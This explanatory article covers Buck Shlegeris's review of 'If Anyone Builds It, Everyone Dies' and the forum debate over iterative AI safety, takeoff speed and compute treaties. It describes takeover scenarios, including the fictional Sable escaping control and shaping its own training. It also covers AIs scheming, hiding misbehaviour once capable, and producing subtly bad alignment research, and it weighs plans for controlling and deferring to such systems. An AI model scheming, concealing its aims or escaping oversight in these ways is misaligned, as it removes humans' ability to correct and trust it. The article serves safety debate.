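# Buck Shlegeris's review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and the dispute over iterative AI safety

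## The book and the review's verdict on it

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is about the danger of artificial superintelligence. Little, Brown and Company published it on 16 September 2025, and it soon reached the New York Times best-seller list. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and Soares is its president. On 17 September, Buck Shlegeris posted a review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded. He recommended the book to lay readers but rejected its thesis. Shlegeris once worked with Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI. He is the chief executive of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to get useful work out of AI systems that may not share their developers' aims.

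Shlegeris, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that powerful AI could end very badly and that AI companies are not nearly careful enough. They disagree about iterative safety, which means finding failures in AI systems while those failures are survivable, testing fixes, and repeating this as the systems grow stronger. Shlegeris thinks most of the effort should go into this work, while Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the technology.

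### The thesis and its terms

Superintelligence, or ASI, means AI that substantially surpasses humans in all mental abilities. Article II of the draft treaty on the book's website defines it by consequence, as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Misalignment means that an AI has goals or behaviour its developers did not intend. AI takeover means that AI systems seize control from humanity, whether or not everyone dies. Shlegeris initially blurred the distinction between takeover and extinction in his review. Ryan Greenblatt, his colleague at Redwood Research, pointed out in a comment that Shlegeris does not confidently expect literally everyone to die even if AIs take over. Shlegeris corrected the text and explained that he mentally substitutes "AI takeover" whenever anyone writes that AI kills everyone.

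Yudkowsky and Soares argue that every person on Earth will die if any company or group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with an understanding of AI at all close to today's. They say this is not hyperbole, and they repeat the thesis on the campaign page *March to Stop Superintelligence*. The book's title omits both conditions, and Shlegeris's main objection concerns the difference between the title and the full thesis.

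Transformer's *Book Review* describes the book's three parts as an explanation of why superintelligence would be dangerous, a concrete scenario of how everyone might die, and an attempt at solutions. Shlegeris liked the first part most and the third least.

### Part 1: how AI systems come to have goals

Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They set up a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, and run a process that gradually changes those numbers so that the system scores better on examples and tasks. Nobody can tell what the system will do just by reading the finished numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training favours systems that pursue goals, because such systems do better at many tasks, but that developers cannot choose which goals a system ends up with.

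They support this mainly with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans only to pass on their genes, but humans came to want sweet food and sex for their own sake, and once they were clever enough, they invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise end up wanting something that only coincided with helpfulness during training, and the difference might not show until the AI had new options.

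Shlegeris thought this part very good and agreed with most of it. He called the treatment of the analogy excellent, with reservations: there are a number of disanalogies that the authors do not discuss, and they almost totally ignore instrumental alignment, in which an AI behaves as its developers wish because doing so serves some other aim of its own. (He does not list the disanalogies. A common one is that developers, unlike natural selection, can watch what they are shaping and change course.)

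Shlegeris also thought that Yudkowsky and Soares answer rather naive counterarguments and leave unanswered most of the ones he encounters in practice, for instance from people on Twitter who know more about AI than the book's intended readers. He had "no idea" whether this was the right choice for a lay audience, and suggested that a separate version for AI Twitter would be handy.

Joe Rogero replied that the online resources contain quite a few of the missing answers. MIRI's communications team assembled a page for each chapter, with common questions and longer discussions, and MIRI's governance researchers helped with a draft treaty. Shlegeris had read only some of this material and thought it somewhat weaker than the book. He was unsure why, but one of his guesses was that the authors and MIRI's staff are very good at making simple conceptual arguments clearly and less good at arguments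 that depend on details. Rogero's point answers the charge that MIRI had nothing to offer informed sceptics, but it is less helpful to a sceptic who has only the book.

### Part 2: the story of Sable

Part 2 tells how Sable, an AI belonging to a fictional company called Galvanic, escapes control and takes over. AI in Context, a video project that retold the story, lists its changes in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to that list, the book's Sable has a human-like long-term memory, runs as one unified mind across many chips rather than as many separate copies like today's systems, and subtly shapes the later training of its own network. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible path from among the plausible ones. They could have had Galvanic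 tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, which would have skipped most of the plot.

Shlegeris judged this part solid. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tries to portray Galvanic as very responsible, but he noticed that the company did not take some countermeasures he would take if he ran a ten-person team there and the rest of the company cooperated. He did not think this hurt the argument much, because readers can take the story to be about a real AI company whose caution is unimpressive.

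In the story, Galvanic discovers how to make Sable think better by running it on many chips in parallel, then massively increases the number in one go, and Sable starts plotting. Shlegeris's one quibble, made in a footnote, was that this jump is somewhat implausible. He accepted that such a technique might make an AI improve very fast, but he thought engineers would increase the number of chips gradually, if only for practical reasons. He conceded that with a company as incautious as he expects, the gradual version probably would not have gone well either.

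Vaniver, another LessWrong commenter, disputed even the "probably", offering as a counterexample OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. Vaniver recalled that an exploratory version ran for a week without much supervision before people discovered how well it was doing.

Vaniver's second argument is more interesting because it accepts Shlegeris's point that the increase would be gradual. Suppose the company runs Sable on 200 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI), then on 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000, and that worrying behaviour first appears at 40,000. The company would see nothing wrong at 20,000, and by 200,000 the model may be capable enough to hide what it is doing. In that case, the company has skipped the whole range in which it could have caught the problem. Doubling the number of GPUs each time would be safer, since it would add runs at 51,200 and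 102,400, but Vaniver asked how confident anyone could be that those steps are small enough.

If misbehaviour starts at *a* GPUs and successful concealment at *b*, a company that multiplies its chips by *r* each time is certain to land in the window between them only if *b*/*a* is at least *r*. A company taking tenfold steps therefore needs a tenfold window to be sure of landing in it. Shlegeris's gradual testing is valuable if the window is wide but nearly worthless if it is narrow, and nobody in the thread estimated its width. Even a run that lands inside the window helps only if somebody is watching. Vaniver conceded some tension in the story here, since a company that puts all its chips on one project would probably have someone watching, but thought a few added details would fix it. The watcher might be an engineer who checks only that the chips are busy.

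### Part 3: what to do about it

Shlegeris's opinion of Part 3 "varied between okay and awful", and he said he would plausibly tell readers to skip it. He had no complaint about its general discussion of why engineering is hard when feedback is poor, the science is immature and things happen fast, as in a nuclear reactor. He also didn't mind its objections to naive safety plans, such as training an AI to be curious so that it will want to preserve humanity.

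One of Shlegeris's complaints was that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss automated alignment research, the plan to use AI systems for the research that makes later AI systems safe, very briefly and do not address its most thoughtful versions. He admitted in their defence that hardly anyone had published those versions, though Greenblatt was about to. RobertM asked whether Part 3 was awful because it failed to answer plans that were not yet public, or for some other reason. Aaron Scher, who presented MIRI's draft treaty in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, also thought the standard too demanding, and defended the chapter that compares alignment research to alchemy. The two commenters seem right on this point, since an author can fairly be brief about a plan that its supporters have discussed mostly in private.

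But Shlegeris had another reason, which is that he thinks the book's remedies are bad. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty, and they suggest restricting clusters of perhaps as few as eight GPUs. Shlegeris put an exclamation mark after that number. It is less strange than it sounds, because it refers to the most advanced data-centre chips of 2024, not the graphics cards in gaming computers. The draft treaty on the book's website sets the threshold at sixteen Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. According to the notes in *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a set of sixteen cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. Anyone with a larger cluster would still own the chips but would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

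The notes also explain why the limit is so low. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft requires monitoring of training runs above 10^22 arithmetic operations and prohibits those above 10^24. At a realistic but optimistic efficiency, sixteen H100s would reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore exceed the monitoring threshold unnoticed, but would find it impractical to train a prohibited model. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce, since inspectors can easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips but may struggle to find one with fewer than 100. The notes leave open lowering the limit to eight H100s later.

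*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a paper that works out such a scheme in detail, concedes that the political will for it does not yet exist. Shlegeris had heard that the online material was more detailed than the book, but said that detail was not his concern. He did not think these were good interventions to push for, and found relatively incremental ones much more promising. He offered no separate argument against the treaty. His view of Part 3 mostly follows from his rejection of the thesis, so the review gives a reader who accepts the thesis little reason to reject the remedy.

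### Why he recommended it anyway

Shlegeris still wrote that he knew of nothing else for lay readers "half as good" at explaining what AI and superintelligence are and why misalignment is a danger. It felt to him like "a shocking oversight" that nobody had written the book earlier. He liked it more than he expected, partly because he normally runs into the authors' writing on technical disputes, which he dislikes, and partly because they presented the arguments more cleanly here than he had seen before. He also enjoyed the prose, unlike Transformer's reviewer.

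The review's comparison with other books deserves some caution, because Shlegeris had not read *Uncontrollable*, an earlier introduction by Darren McKee. When McKee asked about it in the comments, Shlegeris said he would owe him an apology if it turned out to be as good as people claimed. Before listening to the audiobook of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, WilliamKiely had given it a 75% chance of overtaking *Uncontrollable* as his top recommendation. Afterward, he did not think it had.

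Shlegeris was more worried about the authors than about the book. Its success would make them more prominent, and he was not enthusiastic about them as representatives of AI safety. He expected them to be less likable and persuasive in unscripted settings than on the page. He thought their arguments often fail with informed audiences, in part because they know little about empirical machine learning and "sometimes come across as blowhards" to researchers in the field. He did not want important decision-makers taking their advice. He also worried that the book might take an opportunity that someone more reasonable could have used, though reading it eased this worry because he found it hard to imagine anyone writing a much better one.

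Vaniver thought Shlegeris misunderstood the market for such books. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had increased demand for books on the subject, and this one would probably do the same, making it easier for a writer who disagreed with Yudkowsky and Soares to get a publisher or a speaking engagement. Vaniver also doubted that Shlegeris could name a more reasonable person who was willing to write one.

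Shlegeris became less enthusiastic about the book over time. He first wrote in the review that the book was wrong about "a bunch of stuff", and later added "including the thesis". In a later comment under *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he wrote that the wrong thesis now seemed to him a bigger problem than it had at first. He said people like him could recommend the book only with an annoying disclaimer that it is overblown and skips important steps but describes a real problem.

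One commenter answered that the critics did not agree on what was wrong with the book. The commenter found no specific point shared by Shlegeris, the philosopher Will MacAskill, and the journalist Kelsey Piper. The closest was the complaint that the book is not explicit or convincing enough about iterative approaches to alignment. Shlegeris replied that he had discussed this quite a lot with MacAskill and Piper, and that their positions were similar even though they had stressed different disagreements in public. The partial overlap supports him to some extent, since his own main disagreement with the book is about iterative safety.

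In a December 2025 LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's manner in public argument, Shlegeris advised against funding MIRI because he worried that the money would amplify harmful communications from Yudkowsky. A MIRI employee quoted the "shocking oversight" line from his earlier praise of the book and asked how the two opinions fitted together. The employee paraphrased the line as saying it was hard to imagine anyone doing a better job. Shlegeris rejected the paraphrase because he thought many people would have done a somewhat better job. He said his impression of the book had become only a little more negative, and that he had mainly changed his estimate of its influence. He had supported promoting the book while it had some chance of drawing a great deal of attention to AI risk, but he now thought it had moved public opinion less than *AI 2027*, a scenario forecast from earlier that year.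 He added that he would not have shared the view publicly if Yudkowsky's behaviour had not recently angered him. The employee agreed that *AI 2027* had made the larger visible impact so far, but was more hopeful about the book's future and was watching its continuing sales and its use in university courses.

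## Shlegeris's main objection: the years before superintelligence

Shlegeris is "quite sympathetic" to something like the caveated thesis, which is limited to today's techniques and understanding. He objects that the book switches between this thesis and the unqualified claim in its title as if they were the same. The title's claim follows from the thesis only with a further premise. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he describes two arguments for such a premise and finds both doubtful.

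### Two arguments for the title

The shorter argument assumes that little will change before superintelligence arrives:

1. If somebody built superintelligence with today's techniques, in a world like today's, everyone would die.
2. Superintelligence will arrive in a world very much like today's (tricky hypothesis 1).
3. Therefore, everyone will die.

Premise 2 could be true because weaker AI systems barely affect the world, or because superintelligence comes very soon. Shlegeris thought this was Yudkowsky and Soares's argument when he worked with them. He used it himself until about 2020, when he began to change his mind about the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. He no longer attributes it to them, because they take no position on when superintelligence will come and do not want to argue that earlier AI will be unimportant. He thinks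 they rely on a longer argument:

1. If somebody built superintelligence with today's techniques, in a world like today's, everyone would die.
2. Superintelligence might arrive in a very different world. It could be decades away, fairly powerful AI might exist for some time first, and researchers might have much more practice at getting AI systems to do things (Shlegeris calls this "the big complication").
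3. These differences do not change the outlook (tricky hypothesis 2).
4. Therefore, everyone will die.

Both conclusions hold only if somebody builds superintelligence, as the title says.

Shlegeris accepts the big complication but rejects tricky hypothesis 2. The book needs the hypothesis because premise 1 only covers a world like today's. Once Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the world may change, they need a reason to think the outcome will be the same anyway. They may have a good one, but Shlegeris found almost nothing in the book about either the complication or the hypothesis, and he thought this omission would mislead readers even if the hypothesis were true. He pictures superintelligence being developed in a world that already has much more powerful AI than today's, where researchers are used to seeing their systems do unintended things with noticeably bad results.

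He also has reservations about premise 1. The book argues that AI systems will acquire badly wrong goals and conspire against humans, and he finds this argument much stronger for vastly superhuman AI than for AI that is only just superintelligent. He doubts that a takeover would kill everyone, but less so for an AI barely able to take over, because it might have to kill people to get their resources even if it would rather not.

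### What human-level AI would change

In the review, Shlegeris says little about why the intervening years would help. He had been more specific a month earlier, in the comments on MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to extinction risk written mostly by Rob Bensinger. *The Problem* claimed that AI vastly outstrips any human at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. Ryan Greenblatt objected that this was false of Go, chess, essay writing and programming, among other things. A defender of the text conceded that the wording was hyperbolic. The defender estimated that Go programs took about eight years to go from playing at all to vastly outplaying every human, and that chess programs took about forty to go from human level to far above it. The defender suggested a milder version, in which humans usually lose the ability to compete "within just a handful of years",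 and asked whether the core point would survive.

Shlegeris replied that the milder version makes the argument for AI takeover substantially more complicated. Suppose that AI systems about as good as humans at software engineering, machine-learning research, computer security and all other remote work exist for several years before anything wildly superhuman does. They might act as a "fire alarm" by making it much more obvious that AI is a huge deal. Developers could also use them for alignment research, or for jobs they would not trust to a superintelligence. Researchers could study them to learn when severe misalignment appears and which fixes work. Shlegeris expected the human-level systems to pose some danger, but thought developers could probably control them, meaning prevent serious harm even if the systems tried to cause it.

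The warning helps only if somebody acts on it. MIRI argues that clear evidence of danger may not create the political will for a halt, and that AI will become harder to shut down as the economy comes to depend on it. A commenter under Shlegeris's review similarly guessed that the economic momentum of those years would make things riskier overall. The other two benefits depend less on governments, but they require AI labour to be good enough at alignment research and lessons from weaker systems to hold for stronger ones, and MIRI doubts both.

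Shlegeris put the probability of AI takeover at about 35% and said this was not so different from MIRI's view. MIRI's research leaders put the probability of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively. When the defender asked whether a three-year window with near-human AI would change the takeaway, one respondent estimated that it would make takeover a third as likely. A third of 90% is 30%, so a window of that length could explain most of the gap between the two estimates. This comparison is rough because one figure is for extinction and the other for takeover, and the respondent did not give a starting probability.

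A 35% risk is still enormous, and the weaker claims Shlegeris says he would endorse are not reassuring. One is that it is pretty unclear whether humanity will survive. There are reasons to think people might prevent a takeover, but none is airtight, and many require every company with dangerous models to carry out safety measures competently. Another is that the public should demand that AI developers ensure an extremely low probability of extinction, and that developers are not on track to justify confidence in their systems' safety. In one respect his concerns are broader than the book's, because he also sees substantial risk from AI that is not wildly superintelligent. He finds it plausible that humans will cede control to such systems, deliberately or not.

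His preference for relatively incremental measures makes sense if the outcome depends on what several companies do over several years, because each safeguard that one of them adopts can then lower the risk a little. But if tricky hypothesis 2 is true, such safeguards barely change the risk, and a halt is much more attractive.

### The title's caveat

Karl von Wendt, commenting under *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, denied that Yudkowsky and Soares imply tricky hypothesis 2. He quoted the thesis from their first chapter, including its caveat, and took their main claim to be that humanity is much further from solving alignment than from building an AI it might be unable to control. Shlegeris had already granted that Yudkowsky and Soares often state the caveat, so the quotation does not answer him. Von Wendt added that if nobody can stop superintelligence from arriving as soon as it is technically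 possible, the world will not have changed enough to make the title wrong. This is tricky hypothesis 1, so his defense of the title assumes the other disputed premise.

WilliamKiely suggested that the "it" in the title could mean superintelligence built with techniques like today's. That makes the title defensible, but the title then no longer covers a developer with better methods. Another commenter made a better version of this reply, arguing that it makes sense to reject the title only if you have a promising plan for alignment and expect every developer to follow it by default, which the commenter thought unreasonable. Shlegeris's own weaker claims give this some support, since many of his reasons for hope need all the relevant companies to be competent, and he thinks it "very unclear" whether they will be. That is a reason to expect high risk, but it falls well short of making disaster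 nearly certain.

Gunnar_Zarncke thought Yudkowsky and Soares had deliberately left out the subtler arguments, and defended this as a gamble. He guessed that another carefully hedged warning would have a 5% chance of pushing the topic over a tipping point, while the book had a 50% chance of making it a major topic of discussion. Raemon replied that Shlegeris and Yudkowsky both think people should say shocking things only if they are true. Raemon thought that if Yudkowsky shared Shlegeris's beliefs, he would have found an equally bold title that was still honest.

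A contributor who had edited *The Problem* made the best case for leaving out the difference between fast and gradual takeoff. The contributor argued that explaining it would waste space in a brief explainer, since both probably end the same way, and that it was not among the intended readers' main objections. Shlegeris answered with an analogy. Someone who fears an invasion of the United States, but has no strong opinion about which coast will be attacked, would recommend a larger military either way. He thought it would still be wrong for that person to tell people that the invasion will come on the east coast, because a poor description of what you expect makes your argument harder for them to assess.

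The editor preferred a different version, in which MIRI is shouting about an invasion and Shlegeris asks why it won't admit that a west-coast attack would be moderately better. The editor doubted that it would be better, and said that the audience "doesn't know any geography, anyway". Shlegeris thought readers would easily understand the difference between a few years of human-level AI that everyone can see and a superintelligence that arises suddenly. He also said that he would not object to the presentation if MIRI thought gradual takeoff implausible, because they would then disagree only about the facts.

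Shlegeris has the stronger argument here. The editor was only 70% confident that most of the text's points also hold if takeoff is slow, which is a good reason to tell readers about the assumption. (Yudkowsky was more confident, and used an analogy about dragons to argue that gradual progress does not remove the central danger.) Brevity is also a weaker excuse for a book. One commenter under the review sketched a passage that would have been short enough to include. It would say that AI short of superintelligence will probably have changed the world enormously within a few years, list some ways this might help or harm, and add that it would be foolish to rely on the helpful ones. Even a commenter who expected those years to increase the danger agreed that such a section would be good, but rejected the suggested line that the uncertainty should lower the authors' confidence that everyone will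 die.

An advocate of pausing AI accepted that safe superintelligence might be possible in theory, or that humanity might end up fine by accident, but called counting on this "a foolish plan". The commenter also assumed that Shlegeris did safety work only because he felt forced to. Shlegeris agreed that the world is making a huge error by not being far more cautious. He thought people would handle AI risk extremely differently if the median person shared his beliefs, though he was unsure that "pause now" would describe what they did. He said that "we might be okay" is an objection to the claim that AI is almost guaranteed to cause an existential catastrophe, but agreed that it is no objection to the claim that AI might cause one.

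Shlegeris is right about the logic, but his answer does not refute the case for a pause. Someone who accepts his 35% estimate can still favour a pause, just as most people would ground a plane at much lower odds of a crash. The review does not compare how much each approach is likely to reduce the risk, taking into account the chance that governments never agree to a pause. Shlegeris would need that comparison to show that incremental measures are better.

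### Will MacAskill and Kelsey Piper

Shlegeris claims that MacAskill and Piper share his position, and MacAskill did make nearly the same objection. He complained that the book skips what he sees as the crucial period, in which AI moves from a roughly human range to strong superintelligence. In that period, he argued, people could use vast amounts of AI labour to align the next generation of models, and would get a much better idea of what the first superintelligent systems will be like. MacAskill later described a takeover risk of, say, 1% to 40%, to be met with "everything and the kitchen sink". He named Shlegeris among those who share this broad picture, though MacAskill is more optimistic about the odds.

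Piper partly agrees. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, she identifies two premises that the book relies on but barely argues for. One is that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs. She points out that people understand far more about how AI might be dangerous than they did five years ago, and says the book does not prove that the world can't safely wait and learn more. She considers the weakest part of its argument to be the suggestion that a lab might stumble into superintelligence overnight. So she too thinks the book should have included an argument about the intervening years.

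But her other premise is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals. Piper thinks most of the intelligent disagreement with the book is over this premise and comes from people who expect a much better ChatGPT. Shlegeris said he was less convinced than she was that such a system is possible. Piper's review in The Argument is also much closer to the book on policy, since she concludes that no one should be building superintelligence and that it is outrageous that anyone is trying. All three critics see a gap in the book's argument, but they disagree about what to do.

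Bensinger confirmed this gap in his reply to MacAskill, writing that the book does not discuss the possibility of slower progress because it is not particularly relevant to the thesis. He thought slower progress would help only as much as giving alchemists ten years instead of one to turn lead into gold. He also compared gradual takeoff to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one, and pointed out that in the book's own disaster story AI stalls for a while at around human level. The comparisons show that he believes tricky hypothesis 2, but they are not evidence for it. Alchemists could not have succeeded however long they had, and the dispute is about whether alignment researchers are in the same position.

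Bensinger had first read MacAskill as more or less telling governments not to act, which MacAskill firmly denied. MacAskill said that having the option to slow AI down would be extremely valuable, and that he did not oppose government monitoring of computing power. In messages with Shlegeris, Bensinger then said that these points of agreement mattered overwhelmingly more to MIRI than whether the risk was 20–50% or much higher. Shlegeris replied that the book emphasised the stronger claim, so reviewers could reasonably respond to it. If Bensinger is right about what matters most, the book's case was harder to make than it needed to be, because a reader can support a slowdown without accepting the claim in its title.

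### The two hypotheses in late 2026

In September 2025, Max H argued in a comment under *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that both tricky hypotheses looked more plausible than they had four years earlier. Investment in AI was exploding, but mostly because of speculation rather than revenue in the trillions. AI noticeably sped up programming and other office work, without much clear effect on AI research, let alone alignment research. Models were passing harder and harder benchmarks before they had widespread economic effects. Max H thought most people in 2021 would have been surprised that widely available models could reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad while changing the economy so little. Max H said that this should surprise Shlegeris and Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who did most to popularise the idea of gradual takeoff, more than Yudkowsky and Soares.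 Christiano had said in 2022 that he might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, and he later lost it.

AI has since gone far beyond the Olympiad. Frontier systems are now superhuman at solving open mathematical problems (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the 372 results that OpenAI released in October 2026 after giving a model about 4,000 open problems. Of the results, 63% fully solved the problem and another 27% settled special cases. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech et al. very roughly priced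 at $100 to $1,000.

None of these systems surpasses humans in all mental abilities, so they are the kind of AI that Shlegeris said the book neglects. They count against the version of tricky hypothesis 1 in which AI short of superintelligence has a negligible effect on the world. Their effect on mathematics is already large, and djbinder calls it unprecedented in the history of science. However, the gap Max H described between ability and practical effect has not closed. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of the OpenAI results, though he had no doubt that some would follow once people understood the ideas. AI went from Olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis in about sixteen months, which supports the other version of the hypothesis, in which superintelligence comes too soon for the world to change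 much.

Tricky hypothesis 2 is harder to test this way, because it concerns whether such changes improve humanity's chances. Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI labour, since a computer can check a proof. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the OpenAI results came with a complete certificate in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs. No comparable check exists for whether an AI has the goals its developers intended. There is slightly better evidence for the warning Shlegeris hoped for. Aaronson wrote that mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists should press AI companies to pace their progress and work out alignment, and was glad that they were increasingly doing so. This would count against the hypothesis only if the companies responded.

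## Replies in the thread: can AI help finish alignment research in time?

The most direct way for AI to improve humanity's chances before superintelligence arrives is to do alignment research. Two sets of replies to Shlegeris's review discussed whether AI could do enough of this research in time. In one, Aaron Scher thought the field still had almost everything to do. The other was a long exchange about how much time developers would have and whether they could get it without government help.

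### From alchemy to a moon landing

In the highest-rated comment in the early thread under *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Scher defended Chapter 11 of the book, which compares today's alignment research to alchemy. Scher divided the chapter's argument into two claims. The first is that the field is at a very early stage and has no principled understanding of anything. Scher believed this after reading or skimming almost every AI safety paper from 2024. The second is that, before superintelligence arrives, the field cannot mature into a science that gets crucial problems right the first time.

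Scher guessed that Shlegeris rejects only the second claim, because he expects AI systems to speed up the research dramatically. In the analogy, Scher said, Shlegeris hopes to go from alchemy to a first-attempt moon landing in about three years. Scher thought people were right to find this "very crazy at first glance" and, on reflection, found it "only moderately crazy". Scher was glad that Ryan Greenblatt was working on better plans, but thought anyone who heard of such a plan should be very worried about it. Scher thought the state of the field justified a moratorium even without the book's arguments about why alignment is hard.

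The alchemy comparison depends on how difficult the task is, as Scher acknowledged. The alchemists may only need to fly a blimp on the first attempt. If AI improves without big jumps, they may never face a single decisive attempt, and so never need a principled understanding. Engineers ran steam engines for more than a century before anyone worked out thermodynamics, although they also learned from many boiler explosions. The comparison is therefore a fair description of the field, but it does not establish that the field needs a mature science.

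The three years are also calendar years, and many fast AI systems could do far more research in that time than people could. This makes the deadline less absurd than it sounds, provided the AI systems do good work.

### How much time developers would have

Another commenter on *I enjoyed most of IABIED* had never heard "a remotely realistic-seeming story" for a good outcome without something like coordination to hold off superintelligence for quite a while. The commenter gave perhaps a 5–15% chance that somewhat superhuman AI would help humanity coordinate such a delay, and thought relying on that would be terrible.

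A more optimistic commenter found this perspective "pretty wild" and asked where the sceptic expected things to go wrong. The commenter asked whether it would be extremely hard to stop roughly human-level AIs from scheming, which means pursuing aims they hide from their developers, or whether AIs that did not scheme would still be too poorly aligned to take over safety work. The third possibility the commenter raised was that alignment was so much harder than making AI more capable that an AI with a whole year to work could not align a slightly smarter successor.

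The sceptic mainly answered that AI systems will automate AI development, and that everything will then happen much faster. If today's kind of AI improves itself at 1,000 times human speed, the sceptic argued, developers will soon face scheming by vastly superhuman systems. The sceptic thought that somebody must at least stop this feedback loop. The sceptic expected that human-level AIs would also want to stop it, and that one of their first actions would be to coordinate to prevent anyone from building a much smarter system.

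The optimist was less sure that the loop had to be stopped. The optimist put the chance of AI takeover at maybe 50% if takeoff goes at its default speed and developers spend only 5% of their effort on well-targeted alignment work beyond what is commercially useful. One reason the estimate wasn't higher was that progress in capabilities may depend more on computing power than progress in alignment does. Cheap AI labour would then help alignment more, and alignment could get ahead of capabilities. But this works only if the first AIs to take on the work are aligned and wise, which the optimist admitted is not easy.

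Both commenters gave about a 25% chance that a leading developer would have more than a year to spend on safety before rivals caught up. The sceptic concluded that any plan relying on such a lead already fails in the other 75% of cases.

Asked for a realistic story, the optimist gave this one:

1. The US government cares a decent amount and the leading companies are on board, so they try to buy several additional years for safety work.
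2. Developers build AIs at about the level of top human experts, with safeguards meant to hold even if the AIs are scheming.
3. They use a great deal of AI labour to run experiments and develop fixes, which gradually lower the risk of scheming.
4. They relax the safeguards and work on making the AIs trustworthy, including on open-ended tasks that are hard to check. This turns out not to be very hard.
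5. They reach the handoff, the point at which humans entrust safety work to the AIs, and each generation of AIs aligns the next.

The sceptic replied that the first step was itself coordination to delay superintelligence, and that several more years was "definitely" quite a while. The optimist said this probably brought the two of them closer to agreement, but had imagined the whole story fitting into two years of lead time.

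They still disagreed about what to do with the time. The sceptic thought it insane to move towards superintelligence in less than ten years if AI systems could help arrange a longer pause, which seemed much easier. The optimist thought ten years might be much harder to secure than two. They thought it might be easier to align somewhat smarter AIs first, which might then be able to secure more time.

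The shared 25% estimate is a problem for the optimist, because two years of lead time must be less likely than one. If the risk of takeover were 50% with a lead shorter than a year and zero with a longer one, the total risk would be 0.75 × 50%, or 37.5%, slightly above Shlegeris's estimate of 35%. This is a rough illustration, since the optimist's 50% was not specifically for short leads, and hurried developers might not spend even the extra 5%. But it suggests that a good plan for using two years does little to reduce the overall risk unless somebody also makes a two-year lead more likely.

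Yudkowsky raised a different objection in the comments on MIRI's *The Problem*. He expected a company such as Anthropic to fail with or without a couple more years of testing. He granted that if those years were enough, the world could perhaps get them through less drastic measures than a worldwide shutdown.

### Two months of AI labour

Greenblatt's case for a short window rests partly on how much work AI systems could do in it. In an example from the thread under MIRI's *The Problem*, AI systems do 3 million labour-years of work per year, as much as 3 million people. A developer devotes 20% of this to alignment for two months:

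3,000,000 × 0.20 × 2/12 = 100,000 labour-years

That is ten years of work by 10,000 people, though Greenblatt says about eight. Even eight years would be far more work than alignment researchers have done so far.

A MIRI contributor replied that the example assumes aligned AI at the outset, and that capabilities research would gain at least as much. By the same figures, if the other 80% of the labour went into capabilities, that research would gain 400,000 labour-years in the same two months, and alignment researchers would be working on systems that kept changing. How much this matters depends on whether computing power holds back capabilities research more than alignment research, as the optimistic commenter on Shlegeris's review supposed.

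The first point is more serious, because more labour does not fix it. A scheming AI could produce 100,000 labour-years of subtly bad research, and an AI with no hidden aims might do so too. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* calls the reason "garbage-in, garbage-out" and attributes the argument to Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher John Wentworth. People want AI's help with alignment because they do not know how to do it themselves. If they train an AI on research they cannot judge, it may learn to repeat their mistakes, and they will not be able to tell.

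One respondent in the thread under MIRI's text considered whether AIs would be aligned enough to help, and gave about a 60% chance that they will not scheme, in the vast majority of contexts, until somewhat after they outperform top human experts at nearly everything. The respondent gave about a 35% chance that this holds, people have a decent amount of time with such AIs, and the handoff goes fine, which implies a bit less than a 60% chance for the later steps if the first one holds. The respondent also saw other routes to a good outcome, and thought the overall odds felt more like a coin toss than like doom by default.

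A commenter defending MIRI's text distrusted this reasoning. The commenter found the hopeful stories "totally wild" and thought the people telling them were too confident about what the window would be like. The commenter also expected the unlikely routes to safety to tend to fail together, so that several of them would not add up to a likely one. This is a good objection to adding up long shots, such as a breakthrough in reading AI systems' thoughts or AIs that are just kind enough to spare people. It is weaker against the respondent's 35%, most of which rests on one claim about when scheming appears.

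### The plan Greenblatt published

The plan that Shlegeris's review said was coming soon is probably Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which Greenblatt published in February 2026 after a long time as a draft. Greenblatt uses "defer" to mean a nearly complete handoff. AI systems would do virtually all the work of building more capable and better aligned successors, deal with outside dangers such as rival AI projects, and make the strategic decisions. Humans would still decide what sort of future they want, and the AIs would still let humans correct them or shut them down.

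Greenblatt recommends handing off to AIs only slightly above the minimum ability needed, at around the level of top human experts, because smarter AIs are more likely to scheme and harder to oversee. Their extra speed would help little, since expert-level AIs might already run more than 30 times faster than humans. At that speed, each AI would get five years of thinking time in two months. The slow part would be the months humans need to make the handoff safe.

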